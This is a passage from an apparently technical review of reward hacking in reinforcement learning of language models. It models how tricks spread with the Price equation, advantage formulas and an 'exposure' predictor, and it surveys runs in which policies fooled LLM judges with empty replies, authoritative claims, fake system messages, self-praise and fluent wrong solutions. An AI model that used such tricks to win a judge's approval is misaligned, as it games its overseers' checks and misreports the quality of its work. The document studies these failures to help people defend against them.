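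Rad and colleagues found the same winner-take-all pattern among equally good correct solutions, where the one most common at the start displaces the rest. Their equations imply that this also happens among wrong answers when the judge favours them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise uses a "rich-get-richer" effect to illustrate how the policy's state before reinforcement learning shapes the outcome. Two developers with the same judge could therefore end up with different tricks because their starting policies behaved differently.

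A feature can also spread without affecting the judge at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that training obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of a trait from one generation to the next. For each response, let *ω* be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of a trait is then the covariance between the trait and *ω*. For a feature that is either present or absent, this works out as

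change in *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(average *ω* with the feature − average *ω* without it).

The feature spreads if training reinforces responses that contain it, whatever the reason. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues included a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with suggested answers from another person, rewarding only correctness. Their covariance estimates closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

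The match is a weaker test of the theory than it sounds, because the Price equation is true by definition for a trait that can be read off the response. The experiment mainly shows that a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate the equation's terms. The equation also needs the probabilities after the step, so it can account for a change but not forecast it. It is still a useful warning that a phrase that spreads during training may be a trick or may merely occur alongside one. To find out which, someone has to add the phrase to a response or remove it and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

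### A judge that treats all wrong answers alike

Rad and colleagues were mainly interested in whether an unreliable judge ruins training or only slows it down. They divided responses into correct and wrong ones and gave the judge two error rates. The false-positive rate is the acceptance rate of wrong responses, and the false-negative rate is the chance that the judge rejects a correct one. Youden's index, a standard measure from diagnostic testing, combines them:

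*J* = acceptance rate of correct responses − acceptance rate of wrong responses.

A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one that ignores correctness has a *J* of 0. If *w* is the probability of a wrong response, *η* the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the scores, their law of motion is

d*w*/d*t* = −*η* · (*J*/*σ*) · *w*²(1 − *w*)².

The fraction *J*/*σ* is the lead from the formulas above, with correct responses in place of the trick and wrong ones in place of honest attempts. Its sign depends only on *J*. If *J* is positive, wrong responses die out, and noise in the judge affects only how fast this happens. If *J* is zero, the policy drifts at random. If *J* is negative, correct responses die out.

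The researchers tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs. They used test suites to check whether each program was correct and flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
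|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training with a judge that accepted wrong programs only slightly more often than correct ones destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the length limit also contributed, because the model may have written more overlong programs as it got worse, and these automatically scored zero. The evidence that noise leaves the final result unchanged is weaker than the evidence for this reversal at zero. The noisy runs were still well below the clean one when training ended, so they are consistent with eventually reaching the same result but don't establish it.

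The two settings with a *J* of 0.3 also differ, and the law of motion can explain why. When 87% of programs are wrong, a judge that accepts none of them approves few programs, so *σ* is small and *J*/*σ* is about 1.6. A judge that accepts 70% of them approves most programs, and *J*/*σ* is about 0.7. Early learning should be more than twice as fast with the first judge. Rad and colleagues link the result to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas favour the second judge, which never rejects a correct program but did worse here. The runs were probably too short for those formulas to matter.

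### One wrong answer with a high acceptance rate

A policy cannot exploit random flips like those in these experiments, because they give every wrong program the same chance of approval. A trick breaks this assumption of equal chances, because it is a recognizable kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts far more often than the rest.

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 5% of honest errors and 90% of responses with the trick, which are all wrong. The policy gets 15% of its honest attempts right, and this success rate doesn't change. The acceptance rate of honest attempts is then

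*b* = 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.185.

The trick's acceptance rate is nearly five times as high, so it spreads.

| Share of the trick | Correct answers among all responses | Acceptance rate of all wrong answers | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 6% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 7.5% | 51% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 83% | 0.12 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 89% | 0.06 |

*J* starts at 0.89, which would indicate an excellent judge, and stays positive all the way to fixation, by which time the policy has stopped doing the task. A developer who measured *J* before training and applied the law of motion would have expected wrong answers to die out. The danger is hidden in the overall false-positive rate because that rate averages a rare, very successful kind of wrong answer with common, unsuccessful ones. The average changes as the policy changes what it writes, even though the judge stays the same. Rad and colleagues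 allow error rates to vary over time, but that wouldn't correct the prediction, since *J* never becomes negative.

The example makes a second assumption, that the policy can produce correct answers as readily as it produces the trick. If it could, correct answers would win in the end, because the judge accepts them slightly more often (95% against 90%). Rad and colleagues' model treats correct answers as one of several options whose probability training can raise directly. But a policy can put the words "Thought process:" at the start of any response, while each new problem has its own correct answer, which the policy may be unable to find. When the policy makes an honest attempt, its chance of producing a correct answer is only its success rate.

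Real policies lie between the two cases, because training also improves their success rate. With a success rate of *s*, honest attempts in the example have an acceptance rate of 0.05 + 0.9*s*. The trick stops paying once this exceeds *a*, which happens when

*s* > (*a* − 0.05) / 0.9.

If a trick's acceptance rate is 90%, the policy would have to get 94% of its honest attempts right. If the rate is 60%, the policy would need to get only 61% right. Whether a trick takes over can therefore depend on whether it spreads faster than the policy improves at the task. The policy also makes fewer honest attempts as the trick spreads, so it has fewer chances to improve.

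### Why hard prompts favour tricks

A trick has the largest advantage over honest attempts on prompts that the policy rarely solves. Lyu and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by how often their starting policy solved them. About 17% of its attempts succeeded on the hard problems and 76% on the easy ones. With the judge from the previous example, honest attempts have an acceptance rate of about 0.19 when the success rate is 15%, and about 0.73 when it is 76%. If 1% of attempts use a trick with an acceptance rate of 0.9, the trick's expected advantage is 1.80 on a hard prompt and 0.37 on an easy one.

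Part of this difference comes from how much a single approval is worth. In a group of eight, let *q* be the fraction of responses that the judge accepts. An accepted response scores 1 − *q* above the mean. Many programs calculate the standard deviation with a divisor of seven instead of eight (the usual correction for small samples), which gives √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). Dividing one by the other gives the formula that Lyu and colleagues use for an accepted response:

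advantage = √(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

For a rejected response, the corresponding formula is −√(7*q* / (8(1 − *q*))).

| Accepted responses, out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted response | Advantage of a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

(The earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 used a divisor of eight, which gave +2.65 for a single success.) In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) describes the general pattern, in which training reinforces approvals more strongly than it penalizes failures when approvals are rare, and does the reverse when they are common. This helps a policy learn from an occasional correct answer to a hard problem, but it gives an occasional successful trick the same boost.

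With acceptance rates of 0.19 on hard prompts and 0.73 on easy ones, an accepted response would get about 3.5 times as much advantage on a hard prompt. In Lyu and colleagues' runs the ratio was about 2.6, and tricks took hold only on the hard prompts.

Difficulty helps honest learning less than it helps tricks. Under Rad and colleagues' law, with an error-free judge, the improvement per step on a prompt is proportional to (*w*(1 − *w*)) raised to the power 3/2. Improvement is fastest when the policy solves half of its attempts, and only about a third as fast when it solves 15%. Choosing harder training prompts can therefore both slow the policy's progress at the task and make tricks more rewarding.

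The most extreme case is a prompt that the policy can't solve, with a judge that rejects every honest error. Without a trick, all eight responses score zero and the policy learns nothing. If one response happens to use a trick that the judge accepts, its advantage is +2.47, and the trick is the only thing the policy can learn from the prompt.

### What can stop a trick before fixation

A trick can't spread if the policy never produces it. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a response with zero probability stays at zero, and Soubki and colleagues' toy model behaved the same way. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the limit is whether training draws enough samples for the trick to appear. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs generated 76,800 responses, so a trick that the policy used once in a million responses would probably never appear in it.

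Chance also matters for rare tricks. At a share of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain the trick. The judge rejects a few of those responses, and training may make the trick rarer before it has succeeded many times. Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The randomness is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. Drift can eliminate a trick or speed up its spread, but it doesn't favour honest attempts on average.

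Tied scores slow the last stage of the trick's spread. When a trick with a 90% acceptance rate has a share of 99%, all eight scores are the same in about 40% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. If the judge always accepts the trick, the figure is about 94% (with honest attempts accepted 20% of the time). So a few honest responses can survive for a long time. Rad and colleagues calculate that when correct answers are dying out, their share eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so each halving takes about twice as long as the previous one. The same algebra applies to honest attempts here. They don't recover, though, because what the policy learns from the remaining mixed groups still favours the trick on average.

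A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can hold a stable mixture. Many developers add such a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its strength is usually written *β*. Mroueh worked out what happens when each round of training finds the best policy under the penalty, using advantages calculated from the previous round. His result covers responses that always score 1 or always score 0, and the same reasoning extends to a trick and honest attempts with acceptance rates in between. If the starting share is *x*₀, each round sets the share so that

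*x*/(1 − *x*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀) · exp(lead/*β*),

where the lead is the difference in expected advantage at the previous round's share. In words, the policy starts from the original odds of using the trick and multiplies them by a factor that depends on how well the trick pays.

Take the judge that accepts the trick 90% of the time and honest attempts 20% of the time, a starting share of 1% and a *β* of 0.5. The lead is 1.73 at first, so the first round multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by exp(3.46), or about 32. The share rises to 24%. At that share the lead is only 1.45 and the multiplier is 18, so the next round brings the share down to 16%. The third round takes it to 17%, where it settles. The balance is sensitive to the strength of the penalty:

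| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Final share of the trick |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 99% |

The last two rows differ so much because the lead grows again once the trick's share passes 43%. As the judge approves more of the group, the standard deviation falls, and the remaining honest attempts get a heavier penalty. A small reduction in *β* can then take a policy from mixing the trick with honest attempts to using the trick almost every time.

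This mixture differs from the balance between mimics and plain animals, where each form does better when it is rare. Here a response with the trick is 70 percentage points more likely to win the judge's approval at every share, and the policy stays mixed only because moving further from its starting point would increase the penalty more than the reward. If the developer removes the penalty, the trick starts to spread again. The final share also depends on the starting share. With a *β* of 0.5 but a starting share of 10%, the trick ends up at 69%. If the starting model already has a bad habit, a penalty for moving away from that model partly preserves the habit.

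The penalty also restrains real progress, not only tricks. In Mroueh's formula with an error-free judge and a *β* of 1, a policy that starts with a success rate of 15% settles at 57%. The penalty that keeps the trick down to 5% would therefore also prevent much of the learning the developer wants. Mroueh proved that the approval rate at the fixed point is always higher than at the start, but approval can come from either tricks or real progress.

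Rad and colleagues added a KL penalty to their own law of motion and reached a similar conclusion. Any positive *β* replaces complete collapse with a single stable mixture, although a weak penalty can leave the mixture arbitrarily close to collapse. Neither their training runs nor those of Lyu and colleagues tested these predictions, because none of the runs used a penalty. Some evidence suggests that a weak penalty isn't enough. Mroueh cites earlier experiments in which policies gamed even simple, checkable formatting rules when the penalty was small.

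### Strategies that pay on many prompts

The formulas so far describe one prompt at a time. But all prompts update the same weights, so a trick that works on every prompt can be reinforced by all of them, while the knowledge needed to solve one kind of problem may not help with any other.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a trick works on every type of task and starts with 1 response for every 10,000 failed attempts. Each type of task also has its own honest solution, which starts with 1 for every 100. Each training step on a task where a strategy works multiplies that strategy's ratio to failed attempts by 1.01. (This ignores how advantages change as strategies spread.) After 1,000 steps on a single type of task, both ratios have grown by a factor of about 21,000, so the honest solution is still 100 times as common as the trick. If the same 1,000 steps are spread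 evenly over ten types of task, each honest solution gets only 100 steps and its ratio grows by a factor of 2.7. The trick still gets all 1,000 steps and ends up with about two thirds of the responses, while the honest solution has less than 1% on each type of task.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model of reward-seeking, where a policy reasons about what will earn reward instead of simply doing a task in a way that happens to earn it. In the model, more diverse training lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting probability. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each doubling of diversity divides the necessary starting probability by roughly the same factor.

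Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. The researchers verified the framework on different training pipelines and models, and they see such measurements as a way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

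How much varied training helps a trick depends on what the honest solutions have in common. If the types of task all require the same skill, such as careful arithmetic, training on any of them reinforces that skill too, and the trick loses this benefit. The calculation above assumes the opposite extreme, in which the honest solutions share no skill.

A strategy can also spread to prompts where it earns nothing. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, with equal probability. Both characters saw the same multiple-choice questions, each given with one of two labels. Alice correctly answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. It learned to answer as Alice nearly every time, and its accuracy on A rose from 40%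 to 63%. Its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that training can reinforce a whole strategy because of what it earns on some prompts, and that this strategy can displace a better one on others. A trick learned on hard prompts might spread to easy ones in the same way, particularly if training includes few easy prompts where honest attempts would score higher.

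Varied tasks help a fixed phrase only if all the judges grading those tasks accept it. Using several judges with different flaws should therefore reduce the reward from any single phrase. It would not reduce the reward for a policy that identifies which judge is grading it and adjusts its response. By the argument of the toy models, it could even give that policy an advantage over policies that have to learn a separate trick for each judge.

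## Training runs against verifiers that accept empty answers

In the equations, a trick keeps its advantage over honest attempts however common it becomes, and a stronger trick can displace it. Several research groups have trained policies in conditions that come close to testing this. Their judges only check whether a response matches a reference answer, so researchers often call them verifiers. Some of these verifiers approve responses that contain no answer at all. Such responses are always wrong and easy to count, so researchers can follow a trick from its first appearance to fixation.

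### A policy that stopped answering

In the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues described, they trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against a judge ten times as large, Qwen2.5-72B. During training on 30,000 questions, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They then gave it 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94% of them with the same two-word opener and to nearly all the others with similar phrases. The judge still approved about 90% of the replies, even though nearly all of them used the trick.

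The run included a KL penalty, but a very weak one, with a coefficient of 0.01. In the earlier worked example, a strength of 0.25 was already too low to keep the trick's share below 99%. (The training method was a relative of GRPO, so the two numbers are only loosely comparable.)

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten contentless responses, such as punctuation marks and opening phrases, to five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them. The worst case is a judge's highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set.

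| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 6% | 37% |
| Master-RM-7B (hardened) | 0.1% | 3% |

Large models sometimes approve a blank space even when the right answer is in their prompt. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. When they left the question out of the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for blank spaces fell from 88% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 79% to 3% on harder problems. On two sets of general questions, it fell from 51% to 5% and from 62% to only 50%. A judge often needs to see a general question to tell whether two answers to it are equivalent. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority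 of five verdicts was less dependable. It lowered the 72B model's average acceptance rate to 51% but raised the 7B model's to 40%.

The last row of the table shows a verifier that they hardened against such responses. They started with 160,000 labelled judgments and added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, all labelled as wrong. A 7B model fine-tuned on this mixture rejected nearly all of the test responses, although none of them had been in its training data. It also agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. The extra examples explain only part of the low acceptance rate, because the same model trained on the original 160,000 judgments alone already accepted an average of only 1.1% of the test responses. The additions mainly reduced the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

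Zhao and colleagues tested the hardened verifier only on fixed responses. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out this gap in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, and describe another experiment that included training. Before hardening, five of ten runs on one set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on the strings that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but a new search then found other strings that hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

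Newer judges do better, though not uniformly. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026 on 14 kinds of empty response to 471 problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted a bare opener on 1.5% of the problems, a single approving word on 0.4%, and nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone punctuation mark on 85% of them and almost nothing else. Neither model was given the question, which probably helped, so these rates are not directly comparable with the table. A policy that happens to produce the right string may need only one remaining flaw to exploit a judge.

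### A more accurate verifier that failed

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how robust it is in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B policy on mathematics with a two-stage verifier. Hand-written rules checked each answer first, and a small language model then rechecked those the rules rejected, to recover correct answers in unusual formats. With an off-the-shelf 1.5B model in the second stage, the policy's average test score peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone.

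Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same 1.5B model to be a better verifier. It recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and wrongly approved fewer ordinary responses. But after about 450 steps of policy training, the reward suddenly rose while GPT-4o's separate assessment of the responses fell steeply. The policy was producing single symbols and long stretches of gibberish. Training with the original verifier had not failed this way, even though that verifier accepted lone symbols 24% of the time in separate tests, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version.

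The researchers guessed that their policy wasn't capable enough to exploit the off-the-shelf verifier. They also found that a verifier trained to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning was more robust, staying within 0.004 of the independent assessment throughout training.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. A trick has to appear before training can reward it, and the judge has to approve it when it does. They therefore multiplied two numbers measured before training. The first is the trick's propensity, its share of the starting policy's responses. The second is its false-positive rate, which here is the same as the trick's acceptance rate because all the empty responses are wrong. Multiplying the product by the 256 responses in a training step gives the trick's exposure, the number of rewarded uses to expect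 per step at the start:

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

In one of the runs, 2.16% of the starting policy's responses merely claimed, in an authoritative tone, that the answer was correct. The judge accepted 61% of these claims, so their exposure was 256 × 0.0216 × 0.61, or about 3.4. Another 0.39% of responses announced an explanation without giving one. The judge accepted 90% of these, but they were rare, so their exposure was only about 0.9. The claims of authority were the first to increase sharply, after 50 steps.

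A fair test needs tricks for which how often the policy uses them varies independently of how favorably the judge rates them. The 1.5B policy initially produced too few tricks for this, with only 19 of its 174,760 responses belonging to any of the 14 kinds under study. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by empty responses. They made three versions of the starting policy, and each kind of empty response made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

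They trained these policies for 300 steps against seven judges, without a KL penalty. Of the 36 main runs, 24 paired each of four judges with both hard and easy problems, nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were unseeded controls. Every ten steps they sampled 200 answers, each to a different problem. They counted a trick as exploited once the share of answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

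Policies exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first trick exploited was the one of the 14 with the highest exposure, the product of propensity and false-positive rate. The false-positive rate alone would have correctly predicted that trick in six runs, and propensity alone in two. In five runs, the trick ranked highest on neither measure. The 12 results are not fully independent, because the runs started from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues later did six more runs, each from its own starting policy, with two tricks chosen so that exposure favoured one and either propensity or the false-positive rate favoured the other. Exposure predicted the correct trick in all six.

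The false-positive rate is better at distinguishing exploited tricks from unexploited ones, which is an easier task. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, the exploited trick had a higher false-positive rate than the unexploited one in 94% of comparisons, and a higher exposure in 97%. Ranking by judge accuracy, on the assumption that less accurate judges are easier to exploit, gave the right order in only 38%, which is worse than chance.

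Exposure also offers a better explanation for the puzzle that Huang's group left. Lyu and colleagues reused both versions of that verifier. The fine-tuned version accepted the symbol they tested on 63% of problems and the opener on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the off-the-shelf version. When the same starting policies were trained on hard problems, they exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the off-the-shelf version in one. That was the only run in which the off-the-shelf version's highest exposure reached 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any trick succeeded in the main runs. A policy can therefore fail to exploit a flaw because it rarely encounters it.

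### How long a rare trick takes

The time before a trick took off was roughly proportional to one over its exposure. The fitted rule is close to

steps before exploitation ≈ 280 / exposure,

so a trick with an exposure of 2 needs about 140 steps and one with an exposure of 4 about 70. Lyu and colleagues explain this by supposing that a trick takes off after a more or less fixed number of rewards. The actual number varied from 234 to 804, and tricks collected rewards faster than their exposure implied because training was already making them more common.

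The squared growth law from the previous section gives the same pattern. While a trick is rare, its growth is proportional to the square of its share, so halving its starting share doubles the wait. Under the ordinary replicator equation, a rare trick grows exponentially, so halving its starting share would only add a fixed delay. Lyu and colleagues also tried an exponential timing formula, but it correlated less strongly with the observed times (0.73, against an absolute value of 0.84 for exposure). With only 14 cases, this difference is slight evidence for the squared law.

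Their rule also predicted new runs fairly well. All nine tricks that were correctly predicted from exposure took off within the rule's 90% range, but the six in the two-trick runs were all early, taking 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps.

Such delays can make a short trial misleading. In Huang's run, the trouble started at around step 450, so a trial that stopped at step 300 would have shown no problem with the verifier.

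### Why easy problems were safe

On easy problems, no trick spread, even at exposures as high as 9.4. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted 14.7% of the empty responses on both sets, so they were no stricter on easy problems.

The difference came from how often the judges accepted other responses, as the advantage formula implies. In the first ten steps, vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones, so a trick that works 61% of the time had a large advantage on hard problems and none on easy ones. Exposure doesn't reflect this because it counts rewards without comparing them with what other responses earn. Lyu and colleagues also calculated a score that subtracts the average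 acceptance rate, and it separated exploited from unexploited tricks even better (99% of comparisons). The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

This is a form of frequency dependence, but it depends on how common successful honest answers are, not on how common the trick is.

### When a stronger trick takes over

Once one trick began to spread quickly, it usually displaced the others, and each run with exploitation produced only one or two successful tricks. The runs with two successful tricks show when a second trick can still replace the first.

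| Judge | First trick exploited | Acceptance rate | Step | Other trick | Acceptance rate | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model, 1.5B | Claim of authority | 61% | 60 | Empty explanation | 90% | never |
| Same | Claim of authority | 61% | 50 | Empty explanation | 90% | 70 |
| General model, 7B | Lone symbol | 69% | 40 | Reasoning opener | 86% | 50 |
| Same | Lone symbol | 69% | 40 | Reasoning opener | 86% | 170 |
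| Mathematics model, 1.5B | Empty explanation | 90% | 60 | Fake system message | 30% | never |
| Same | Empty explanation | 90% | 50 | Fake system message | 30% | never |

In the first four runs, the more common trick spread first, but the judge accepted the other trick more often. In three of those runs, the other trick spread later and had replaced the first by step 300. In the last two runs, the judge more often accepted the trick that spread first, and the other trick did not replace it.

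At the start of the second run, the judge accepted about 21% of all responses. By the advantage formula, a claim of authority then had an expected advantage of about +0.96 and an empty explanation about +1.67. Training still reinforced claims of authority faster overall because they were more than five times as common. Once they had filled the groups, the average acceptance rate was close to their own 61%, so their advantage was almost zero. Training could still reinforce empty explanations, which had an advantage of about +0.59, but it would have discouraged honest attempts, whose advantage would have been about −0.8 if their acceptance rate had stayed at 21%.

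A replacement trick also has to stay in the policy's outputs long enough to use that opening. In the first run of the table, empty explanations disappeared before they could take over, although they started with a higher exposure (1.35) than in the second run (0.89). The policy used them only once or twice per step at the start, so they may have disappeared by chance. Exposure measured before training predicts the first trick, but not the runs in which another trick will replace it.

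Six runs, including two main runs, had a second takeover. In all six, the second trick had a higher false-positive rate than the first in the tests before training, and the judge also accepted it more often between the two takeovers. The false-positive rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of which trick takes over first, but a much better predictor of which trick can follow it.

### Blocking one trick

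Developers who discover a trick may add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating an earlier run four times from the same starting point, automatically rejecting one kind of empty response throughout. All four policies still exploited the judge.

In two runs, blocking the trick with the highest false-positive rate, which had not been the first to spread, did not change which trick the policy exploited. In the other two, blocking the trick that had spread first led to a different trick replacing it after only 10 or 20 steps. In one of these, the replacement was the trick with the second-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted trick failed to spread because the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% average for all responses, and the third-ranked trick spread instead. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in three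 of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none.

A rule against one trick doesn't reduce the reward for exploiting the judge's other flaws. The rule would work better if the next-best trick had very low exposure, but these policies had already learned 14 kinds of tricks, so they always had a substitute.

That seeding is also the main limit on what we can infer from these runs about ordinary training. Without it, the policy's highest possible exposure was below 0.03. The timing rule would then predict a wait of roughly 10,000 steps, though that is far outside the range of the data. The unseeded control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Zhao's and Huang's policies found their tricks without deliberate seeding, so natural propensities are sometimes high enough. Contaminated training data could also raise them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of the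 solutions that models learned to imitate contained cheating, and two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

The study also trained only one small policy, for 300 steps, on mathematics problems with integer answers, and its detectors looked only for known kinds of empty response. A larger policy might find other kinds. Such a narrow setup is common in the field. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

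### Tricks attached to real work

An empty response replaces the honest attempt, so performance necessarily collapses as empty responses spread. A trick that can accompany an honest attempt may do less harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw, which they varied between runs. In some runs, the checker approved any response containing a certain word.

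When the trick was a polite opening word, the policy learned to put it before mostly correct working. Its success rate rose but levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect checker. Once every response earned the full reward, the policy had nothing more to learn from. When the trick was the name of a programming language, success fell below 1%. The policy had learned to write code and then invent the output, rather than just insert the word.

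Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a phrase were better or worse than average before the phrase spread. Common phrases found in worse responses led to collapse, while those found in better responses led to a plateau. Rare phrases found in better responses still spread, because training reinforced them along with the correct answers, but other rare phrases usually faded. A lower initial error rate did not always lead to a better policy. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policy trained against it ended up worse, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently high or low.

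Using the perfect checker on one training step in ten brought the plateau runs close to normal, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded word and combined it with correct working, because the word still increased the reward on steps scored by the flawed checker and didn't reduce it on the others.

### Accepted errors that don't spread

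Some errors earn rewards throughout training without becoming more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5B model to write short programs, using the roughly three tests per task that came with a public collection in some runs and about 100 additional tests per task in others. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and close to half of the suspicious programs they approved were wrong. Yet the share of such programs began at its long-run level and did not grow in 400 steps. On separate tasks, the two kinds of run ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

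Zhang concludes that the tests were rewarding mistakes the model already made, not teaching it a way to cheat. The 55 wrong programs in the most common category of approved error were all different. A bug that passes the tests on one task is of little use on another, whereas a bare opener works on any question the judge grades. An undetected bug also earns no more reward than a correct program.

Whether policies learn to give empty responses also depends on the judge's task. The judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* saw only a word problem and a proposed solution, with no reference answer. The policies fooled them with fluent but wrong solutions. One approved solution set up every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Under a 3B judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 7B judge was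 harder to fool but still accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. No fixed phrase identified these responses, so a detector for empty answers would not have flagged them.

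## Training runs on open-ended tasks with a frozen judge

Medical advice and essays have no reference answer, so the judge scores their quality instead of checking whether they are correct. A policy can then raise its score by using a trick in more responses or by using more of it in each one, for example by adding more padding. The dose is the amount of the trick in a single response.

How heavily responses use a trick matters most once all of them use it. If the trick is all-or-nothing, the scores in each group then tie and training stops, but if it comes in degrees, the scores can still differ. Suppose all eight responses in a group contain padding, four with two extra paragraphs and four with three, and the judge gives the shorter ones 0.90 and the longer ones 0.91. Normalizing the scores within the group turns this small difference into advantages of −1 and +1, so training keeps increasing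 the padding until longer responses stop scoring higher or reach a length limit.

### A judge with a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which mistakes a judge makes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding the mistakes themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores each response against a rubric, and the other only looks for one chosen feature:

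training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The researchers estimate quality using only the rubric score, which they call the clean reward. Two of them graded a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the clean reward by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on two datasets, one of instructions to follow and one of medical questions. The rewarded feature was either certain words, a warm tone, praise of the response itself, or a fixed format, which made eight settings in all. The policy learned the trick in six of them. The onset in the table is the step at which the training reward had pulled away from the clean score and the trick had become common among the highest-scoring responses. (The next part explains the odds ratio.)

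| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

In every run but the one with the fixed format, five of the six, the trick's share rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. A trick can therefore earn a high reward and still spread slowly because the policy often fails to carry it out.

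The policy did not learn to use a warm tone on the instructions or the fixed format on the medical questions. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that both features were too rare there for the policy to discover in the time available.

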